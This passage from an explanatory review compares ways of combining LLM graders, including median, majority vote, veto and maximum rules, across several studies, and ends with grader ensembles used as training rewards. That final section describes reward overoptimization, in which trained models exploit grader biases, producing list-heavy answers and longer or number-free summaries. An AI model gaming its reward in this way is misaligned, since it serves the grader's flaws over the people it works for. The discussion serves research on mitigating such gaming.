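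### Nine data sets without a win for the median

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* contains the most direct test of the median. Three inexpensive graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) marked answers from nine data sets, one criterion at a time, and the researchers compared their marks with human marks. Seven data sets use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for essays by English learners. The other two, chemistry answers and replies to health questions, use yes-or-no criteria, for which the median is a majority vote.

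The table gives exact accuracy in percent and differences in percentage points. The leads over the second-best member come from a slightly different selection of the same answers.

| Data set | Best member | Its accuracy | Its lead over the second-best member | Median minus best member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | Gemini | 29.9 | 14.7 | −12.8 | −14.8 to −10.7 |
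| Whole dialogues (FED) | Gemini | 60.5 | 8.2 | −3.1 | −7.4 to +1.7 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | Gemini | 54.4 | 8.0 | −8.0 | −12.1 to −4.0 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | Luna | 71.5 | 3.9 | −2.0 | −5.1 to +1.1 |
| Health replies (HealthBench) | Gemini | 79.6 | 3.2 | −2.2 | −4.7 to +0.2 |
| Topical-Chat replies | Gemini | 70.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| Dialogue turns (FED) | Gemini | 65.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −3.0 to +2.5 |
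| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | DeepSeek | 79.2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | – |
| PersonaChat replies | Gemini | 74.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.3 |

The chemistry row has no interval because the study compares the vote with Jev, the fast classification model, which was the most accurate grader but not one of the three graders that voted. The vote scored 2.8 points lower than Jev, with an interval from −5.4 to −0.1.

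The median did not beat the panel's best member on any of the nine data sets. It lost heavily on the essays and the assistant replies, and came closer on the other seven. It generally lost by more when the best member was further ahead of the second-best (rank correlation 0.82). Part of this correlation arises because a lucky result for the best member increases its lead over both the second-best member and the median.

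#### Three harsh graders

The essays show how the median can do so much worse than the best single grader. All three graders marked them too low on average, Gemini by 0.77 levels, DeepSeek by 1.16 and Luna by 1.28. When DeepSeek and Luna both gave a lower mark than Gemini, the median was also lower than Gemini's mark, and usually further from the human mark. The median matched the human mark exactly in 17.1% of cases, hardly more often than DeepSeek (15.0%) or Luna (14.1%).

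Harsh marking was common on the other data sets too. Of the three graders' 21 offsets on the seven data sets with ordered levels, only two are positive, both below 0.2 levels. This probably explains why the higher of the two middle scores was usually more accurate than the lower one when Jev joined as a fourth grader. On the assistant replies, the lower score was 9.5 points less accurate than the best grader, and the higher score was 0.6 points less accurate. On whole dialogues, the lower score was 8.8 points less accurate than the best grader, and the higher score tied with it.

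Correcting the offset helped far more than changing the rule. When the researchers raised every essay mark by one level, Gemini's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 59.6% and Luna's from 14.1% to 46.8%. Two human raters agree on 51.4% of the marks. The researchers chose the shift using the same essays, but choosing a single whole number can cause little overfitting.

The graders also shared a harsh bias in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored other models' diagnoses of real patients. The ensemble was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers used the mean because the three graders agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage. They later calibrated the scores using 300 expert scores.

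#### How firm the result is

Here too, choosing the best grader by its accuracy on the test answers inflates that accuracy. If the three LLM graders and Jev were equally good and their measurement errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the four would look about 1.7 points too accurate on the 360 marks for Topical-Chat replies. Most of the small losses in the table could therefore be ties or small gains. The losses of 12.8 and 8.0 points are much too large for this bias to explain.

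Exact accuracy is also an imperfect measure of grading. Predicting the same grade for every assistant reply is right 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three graders or their median.

The pattern still held when the researchers changed the set-up. They had the graders mark all of an answer's criteria at once, asked for more reasoning, and switched to more expensive models from the same companies. They also replaced Jev with Perplexity's Decider, another classification model. The 95% interval for a median never lay entirely above the most accurate grader in these set-ups. It came closest again on Topical-Chat replies, with the more expensive models and the Decider, where the interval for the higher middle score ran from 0.0 to +5.9 points.

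### Graders that repeat each other's confident errors

Jev looked like a promising fourth member because, unlike the other graders, it returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. To see whether it also makes different mistakes, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors on each of the seven data sets with ordered levels, 84 in total. The three LLM graders gave the same wrong mark as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), and their median did so in 82 of the 84 cases.

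Independent errors would have produced a repeat rate of 50.3%. The researchers calculated this from how often each grader gives the same wrong mark to other answers with the same criterion and human mark, so the figure already allows for the graders' shared harshness.

Many of these errors are debatable, since the human raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 that had several ratings. A smaller sample from the health replies is more convincing. Physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 confident errors there, and the LLM graders still repeated these 12 errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, against 10 expected. When Jev's less confident errors are included, the graders repeated a smaller share, between 58% and 68% across the seven data sets, compared with 27% to 54% expected.

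Even so, at least one grader often had the right mark. Outside the essays, all four graders were wrong on only 17% to 32% of the marks with ordered levels. On Topical-Chat, choosing the most accurate grader for each mark would have given the right answer 83% of the time, against 66% for Gemini. The 83% figure overstates what any real rule could achieve, because the scale has only three levels and four graders who disagree will often include the right one by chance.

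### Near-equal graders in SLMJury

Ensembles gained little in *SLMJury*, where 16 small open models judged whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. Each model gave 64,824 verdicts, which a program checked against the known answers. The five best graders were all between 88.2% and 89.6% accurate, so unequal accuracy among them can't explain the small gain.

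The best three-model vote combined Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. It beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 verdicts. If the three models had made independent errors, their vote would have been right 96.8% of the time instead of 89.6%. Voting therefore achieved less than 1% of the gain over Phi-4 that independent errors would have produced.

The other graders were accurate enough to help, but they made too many of the same mistakes. By the odds rule above, two independent graders improve on Phi-4 if each is right more than 74.5% of the time, and 14 of the other 15 models were.

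*SLMJury* concludes that Phi-4 alone was more accurate than any ensemble tested, but the paper's own figure of 89.61% for the best ensemble contradicts this. The advice to use one grader is still sensible because two more add so little accuracy.

The study also let graders see and criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, which made them less accurate. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures, reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 87.81% for that model alone. The best debate between different models was 3.29 points less accurate than its strongest member. *SLMJury* suggests that a confidently stated wrong verdict can lead a grader that was right to change its own.

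### When most of the graders are wrong

The counterpart to Condorcet's theorem is that if independent voters are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. This probably explains much of a result in *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), where graders sorted descriptions of events into four levels of plausibility. The hardest to sort were events that are only just implausible, such as a hockey player catching the ball in the middle of a soccer field. The best grader was right on 57% of these.

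The researchers tested 11 set-ups, made from six models with different reasoning settings. They divided the set-ups into a stronger group of six and a weaker group of five, and took each group's majority vote on 30 of the hard events. The weaker group's vote was right on 33% of them, compared with 47% for its best member. The stronger group's vote was also less accurate than its best member, by 9 percentage points.

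Baghel and colleagues attribute the losses to correlated errors. Shared errors certainly limited what a vote could achieve, since all 11 set-ups missed the same five events. But the weaker group would probably have lost with independent errors too. If five independent graders are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. If they all make identical errors, it stays at 40%, so correlation would actually reduce the damage. (This calculation counts verdicts only as right or wrong. With four levels, wrong votes can also split and let a minority win.)

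These numbers are small, with the weaker group's vote getting 10 events right and its best member 14. But a vote can also do worse than the best member on the hardest answers in any data set, even if the graders do well on average. Voting then raises accuracy on the easy answers and lowers it on the hard ones.

### Debate speeches and crowdfunding projects

Combining weak graders can also help. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the models' rankings with the average ratings of 15 people per speech. An ensemble of three weak graders (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) improved the Kendall correlation by 0.05. A larger ensemble of strong graders, each with a correlation above 0.5, brought no improvement. The description of the experiment doesn't specify the combining rule or whether the 0.05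 gain is over the best of the three weak graders or over their average.

One explanation is that weak graders have more noise of their own to average out. Another is that combining GPT-4.1-nano with two other models may have offset some of its unreadable outputs, which the study recorded as a score of −1. GPT-4.1-nano had trouble producing readable outputs with the standard prompt.

The strong graders tended to give lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by older language models, which would lower their QWK. Sternlicht and colleagues saw a similar effect with weighted kappa, which was higher for Llama-3.1-8B than for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller model ranked the speeches less well.

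*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on forecasts, which can be checked against a definite outcome. The models compared 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. After the campaigns closed, the researchers checked the predicted rankings against the sums raised. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a rank correlation of 0.74 and 79% of the pairs in the right order, and no ensemble of models beat it.

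This is weak evidence against ensembles because it comes from only 30 projects, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.50 to 0.87. Csaszar and colleagues also used the same 30 outcomes to identify the best model, so anyone choosing a model before the campaigns closed could easily have picked a worse one.

### Choosing members that complement each other

All the ensembles in *SLMJury* came from its five most accurate graders, although its 16 graders could form 560 groups of three. The most accurate graders may be near-duplicates of one another. Li and colleagues cite *Don't always pick the highest-performing model*, a 2026 paper by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu.

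Suppose grader A gives the right yes-or-no verdict on 80 of 100 answers, and either of two pairs could join it on a panel. B and C are each right on 78 answers but make nearly the same mistakes as A. D and E are each right on 70, but their mistakes are independent of A's and of each other's.

| Pair | Both right where A is wrong | Both wrong where A is right | Vote with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 2 | 3 | 79 |
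| D and E | 10 | 7 | 83 |

The weaker pair forms the better ensemble with A. To find this out, someone who already knows that A is the best grader needs expert marks only for the answers on which both other graders overrule A. There are 5 such answers for the first pair and 17 for the second.

*SLMJury* agrees that such ensembles might do better, but says that building them requires knowing in advance which grader will be wrong on which answer. This is too pessimistic, because a sample of expert-marked answers is enough to estimate how often two graders correctly overrule a third, as long as future answers resemble the sample. The best of 560 groups would still need to be tested on new answers, and the gain may be as small as when Li and colleagues swapped top graders for lower-ranked ones.

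Partners like D and E may also be rare among real graders. On the learner essays, the Decider matched the human mark 47.1% of the time, far more often than Gemini. Gemini was right only 9.4% of the time when the Decider was wrong, compared with 52.8% when the Decider was right, so it could seldom correct the Decider's mistakes.

### The results side by side

Among the panels in the table below whose combining rule is known, the largest gain over the best member came from averaging scores. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five models as graders of answers in Indian languages, and the mean of their scores also beat the best single model on two of three criteria. But these studies differ in too many other ways to show that averaging caused the gains.

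| Study | Task and measure | Rule | Ensemble | Best member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues | Natural Questions, kappa | Vote | 0.763 | 0.749 | +0.014 |
| Verga and colleagues | TriviaQA, kappa | Vote | 0.906 | 0.902 | +0.004 |
| Verga and colleagues | HotpotQA, kappa | Vote | 0.867 | 0.873 | −0.006 |
| Verga and colleagues | Ranking chatbots, Kendall correlation | Average | 0.778 | 0.730 | +0.048 |
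| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Learner essays, accuracy | Median | 17.1% | 29.9% | −12.8 points |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Assistant replies, accuracy | Median | 46.4% | 54.4% | −8.0 points |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Five other sets with ordered levels, accuracy | Median | 57.4% to 73.9% | 60.5% to 74.6% | −3.1 to 0.0 points |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Chemistry answers, accuracy | Vote | 78.2% | 79.2% | −1.0 points |
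| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Health replies, accuracy | Vote | 77.4% | 79.6% | −2.2 points |
| *SLMJury* | Correctness of solutions, accuracy | Vote | 89.61% | 89.55% | +0.06 points |
| Baghel and colleagues, weaker group | Hard plausibility judgements, accuracy | Vote | 33% | 47% | −14 points |
| Baghel and colleagues, stronger group | Hard plausibility judgements, accuracy | Vote | – | – | −9 points |
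| Sternlicht and colleagues, weak graders | Debate speeches, Kendall correlation | Not named | – | – | +0.05, baseline unclear |
| Sternlicht and colleagues, strong graders | Debate speeches, Kendall correlation | Not named | – | – | No gain |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Crowdfunding forecasts, rank correlation | Combined forecasts | No higher than 0.74 | 0.74 | No gain |

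## When one dissenting grader should decide

If graders only pass or fail an answer, taking the minimum gives each grader a veto, because one fail is enough. With three graders, the median fails an answer if at least two of them fail it, and the maximum only if all three do. A veto suits graders whose errors are mostly lenient, as LEXam's were, or a user for whom passing a bad answer is much worse than failing a good one.

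Suppose three independent graders each pass a bad answer with probability 0.3 and fail a good one with probability 0.1. If the minimum grade decides, an answer passes only when all three graders pass it. All three pass a bad answer $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time and a good answer $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of the time, so the minimum fails 27.1% of good answers.

| Rule | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Mistakes per 1,000 answers if 100 are bad |
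|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 30.0% | 10.0% | 120 |
| Minimum | 2.7% | 27.1% | 247 |
| Median | 21.6% | 2.8% | 47 |
| Maximum | 65.7% | 0.1% | 67 |

The median makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single grader. The minimum and the maximum each reduce one kind and increase the other.

### What a lone fail is worth

The minimum and the median of three graders give different verdicts only when exactly one grader fails the answer. This happens to 18.9% of bad answers and 24.3% of good ones. If 10% of all answers are bad, the lone dissenter is right only 8% of the time. The minimum is then worth using only if passing a bad answer does at least 11.6 times as much harm as failing a good one.

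More generally, let $b$ be the share of bad answers, $C_{\text{pass}}$ the cost of passing a bad one and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of failing a good one. The minimum has a lower expected cost than the median when

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{fail}}} > \frac{0.243}{0.189} \approx 1.29.$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the minimum makes the fewest mistakes when more than 56% of answers are bad, the median when between 5.8% and 56% are, and the maximum when fewer than 5.8% are.

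When faults are rare, even a fairly good grader produces mostly false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested graders that look for faults in AI agents' work. One grader flagged 84% of "loud" faults and 45% of "silent" ones, but also 33% of faultless runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If a second, independent grader of the same quality also had a veto, the share of faultless runs flagged would rise to 55%.

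#### When the graders' mistakes are correlated

Correlated mistakes weaken the veto. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* corrects its predictions for correlated votes with a *beta-binomial* model, in which some answers are more likely than others to mislead every grader. If each grader makes a given mistake with average probability $m$, and the correlation between two graders' mistakes is $r$, all three make it with probability

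$$m\,\big(m + (1-m)\,r\big)\,\frac{m + (2-m)\,r}{1+r}.$$

The table applies this model to the three graders above.

| Correlation | Minimum: bad passed | Minimum: good failed | Median: bad passed | Median: good failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 27.1% | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.2% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.8% | 12.8% | 29.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured among nine graders, the minimum passes more than four times as many bad answers as it would with independent graders, but it also fails fewer good ones. If 10% of answers are bad, the minimum beats the median once passing a bad answer is more than 6.3 times as bad as failing a good one, compared with 11.6 times for independent graders. At a correlation of 0.8, the minimum of three graders does little better than a single grader.

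This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally correlated on good and bad answers, which may be too kind to the veto.

### Fourteen graders that rarely object

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then graded every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 7.6% of them invalid.

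Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

The researchers therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. They wanted to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid, so their main measure was the largest error in that estimate across the six models.

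| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original outputs | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired outputs | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, repaired outputs | 2.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled data sets | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from missing verdicts. The software could not match a grader's output to the feedback in 9.7% of cases, which repairs cut to 3.5%. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted against the item. The veto counts only "invalid" votes, so a missing one does no harm. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a project summary from AICET at the National University of Singapore, compares an error of 14.8 for the majority vote with 2.8 for the veto, but the fair comparison uses repaired outputs, where the errors are 4.8 and 2.8.

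A strict minimum would have rejected far too many valid items. The 14 graders unanimously accepted only 58% of them, close to the 56% expected if each had independently accepted 96%. Yet all 14 missed 26% of the invalid items. If each had independently missed 80%, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. A veto therefore works poorly here, because the false alarms were almost independent and added up, while the graders shared many of their misses.

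#### A small error in the total

The veto's error was low because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled in the total, not because it graded individual items well. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, against 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. As a share of all feedback, it wrongly accepted 5.2% and wrongly rejected 4.2%. It judged 90.6% of items correctly, but accepting everything would have been correct for 92.4%. Only about 36% of its rejections were correct.

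The estimates of the total are also less impressive than they look. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels. The veto's largest error on held-out models, with the original outputs, was 4.4 points. The true shares of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, so guessing 91% for every model would never be off by more than 4.5 points.

For verdicts on individual items, the rates above allow a rough comparison between the 14-grader veto and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. If 7.6% of the feedback is invalid, Gemini is the better choice for anyone who thinks accepting an invalid item is at least 6.3 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. A lower veto threshold might do better than either.

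#### Correcting for agreeable graders

The regression estimates how agreeable each grader is and corrects for it. Let $g$ be the share of a model's feedback that is valid, $t$ the share of valid feedback that a grader accepts, and $c$ the share of invalid feedback that it catches. The grader then accepts a share

$$p = g\,t + (1-g)(1-c).$$

If a grader with $t = 0.96$ and $c = 0.25$ accepts 94% of a model's feedback, solving for $g$ gives 90.5%. A one-point error in the acceptance rate $p$ changes $g$ by nearly five points, so correcting with one such grader is risky. The regression fits all 14 models and all 14 graders together. It estimates 42 unknowns from 196 acceptance rates and penalises estimates that differ from the values measured on human-labelled feedback.

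Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, it matched the best ensemble, and with labels for five models, its error fell to 1.2 points. Training on five of the six labelled sets leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of errors on single models, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. The claimed twofold improvement may therefore be overstated. Guessing the average share of the other five models would have been off by 2.3 points on average. But Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled sets, even the worst selection of sets gave a smaller maximum error than the best ensemble.

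The method assumes that a grader is equally agreeable towards every model. It also corrects only the total and doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it is no use for marking individual students.

### One pass is enough at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers, had the opposite problem. Most of its graders' flags were false, and real faults had become rare. The graders check the products' answers for faults such as a mishandled safety crisis or a response that breaks off halfway, and human analysts review the flags. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

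*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed 21 of these graders, each of which looks for one kind of fault. The system now runs the same grader up to five times and flags an answer only if every run fails it. This is the maximum rule, because one passing run is enough to clear an answer. The software stops at the first passing run, so most answers need little more computation than a single run. Answers with split verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list.

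On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new system also caught all 570 egregious failures in a separate set that the team had constructed. Before the change, capture rates ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the grader.

The maximum rule can't explain most of this. The team also rewrote many of the rubrics to count only clear, serious faults, and chose each grader's model individually. The extra correct flags must come from those changes, because requiring more failed runs can only remove flags. Five of the 21 graders still use a single run. One of them, which checks whether the language is too hard for the student's grade, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

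The best evidence on the effect of the rule itself comes from three graders whose rubrics the team did not change at first. Requiring three failed runs instead of one cut their flags by about 40%. The same cut across all 4,002 flags would leave about 2,400, of which at most 24 would be correct, a precision of at most 1%. Rohlfs and colleagues also think the rubric changes were the main cause of the improvement.

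The 40% figure also suggests that repeated runs make much the same mistakes, since three independent runs would almost never agree on a rare false alarm. In the beta-binomial model, a 40% cut in rare flags implies a correlation of about 0.72, slightly above the range that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports for MiniMax models.

The precision figures probably make the new system look better than it is, since the team tuned it on the same 2,482 cases and the two audits of the flags used different methods. The egregious failures are unambiguous by design, so catching all of them is little evidence of how well the system catches moderate faults. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. MagicSchool can use it because a separate system handles urgent alerts, and a missed flag here only delays a product fix.

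### Scores as training rewards

Developers also train language models by rewarding them for answers that a grader scores highly. The model then learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. Even a grader that is unbiased on ordinary answers becomes too lenient on the answers that training selects, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Using the minimum score looks attractive here because an answer then earns a high reward only if every grader scores it highly.

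#### The 2023 experiments

The early work used *reward models*, which are language models trained on human preferences to output a score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement.

Coste and colleagues had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, then picked the one with the highest combined score from the ensemble. When they deliberately flipped a quarter of the preference labels, picking by the mean score from more and more answers eventually made the chosen answers worse, but picking by the minimum didn't. In reinforcement learning, using the minimum reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model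 needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the trained model noticeably worse. The researchers compared the ensemble with the average performance of its members, not with the best member.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and found the minimum worse than the other rules overall, although it came slightly ahead of the mean for smaller reward models on one summarisation task. When a reward model is trained on comparisons, all its scores for a given prompt can shift by the same constant without changing how the answers rank. The minimum might then just pick the model with the lowest constant, so the researchers added a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

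No rule for combining the reward models' scores, not even a veto for each model, could remove the faults that every model rewarded. After training, about half of an assistant's answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and training for factual accuracy produced summaries that left out numbers.

#### What later work added

Some later papers kept the minimum and made it more efficient or applied it elsewhere. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) takes the minimum of several output layers on one shared model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends it to a training method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the ensemble with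 a single reward model, trained to give low scores to answers that a competing language model produces to exploit it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are the two ends of one formula. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the cautious reward is

$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{-x_j/\beta}\right).$$

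The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. For the scores 3, 8 and 10, the mean is 7, the minimum is 3, and the formula gives 5.0 when $\beta$ is 2. A low score can thus count for more than the others without deciding the result alone. In this theory, the minimum is right only if the reward models could be arbitrarily wrong. The paper derives the formula but doesn't show that using it trains better models.

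Two other theoretical results confirm the limit that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model trained on the average of reward models with a shared bias ends up fitting that bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by all the graders if it varies from answer to answer. They also prove that the average score can overstate the quality of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus a fixed offset, where $v$ measures the size of the average's error. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 raises the square-root term by 73%. Adding graders can lower $v$, but not below the level set by the shared error.

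#### Prompted graders as rewards

Recent experiments with prompted LLM graders give little support to plain averaging. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model trained with one grader averaged 69.3% on a set of benchmarks, while models trained with five graders averaged 66.2% to 67.7%, depending on the rule for combining them. The paper suggests that the graders used the scale differently, so averaging their scores made the ranking less clear.

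In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions and scored it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics.

| Grader or ensemble used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best of five single graders | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, mean | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, mean, without disputed answers | 0.347 |
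| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, mean, without disputed answers | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

The confidence weights give more influence to a grader that puts most of its probability on one score. If the two scores for an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale, the method treats the answer as disputed and gives it the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so it doesn't affect training.

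The best combination beat the best single grader, but the result may not be robust. Dropping disputed answers helped one pair of graders, but the other pair, with plain averaging, still scored well below DeepSeek alone. Scores also varied erratically with the threshold for dropping answers. On a 1,000-question subset, DeepSeek and Gemini together scored 0.301 at a threshold of 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%, compared with 0.314 when nothing was dropped. Differences between training runs could easily produce this pattern. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training with five seeds, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

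Dropping disputed answers is the opposite of a veto, because a lone low score has no effect on training. Liu and colleagues warn that this could discard cases where one grader correctly flagged a safety problem the other missed.
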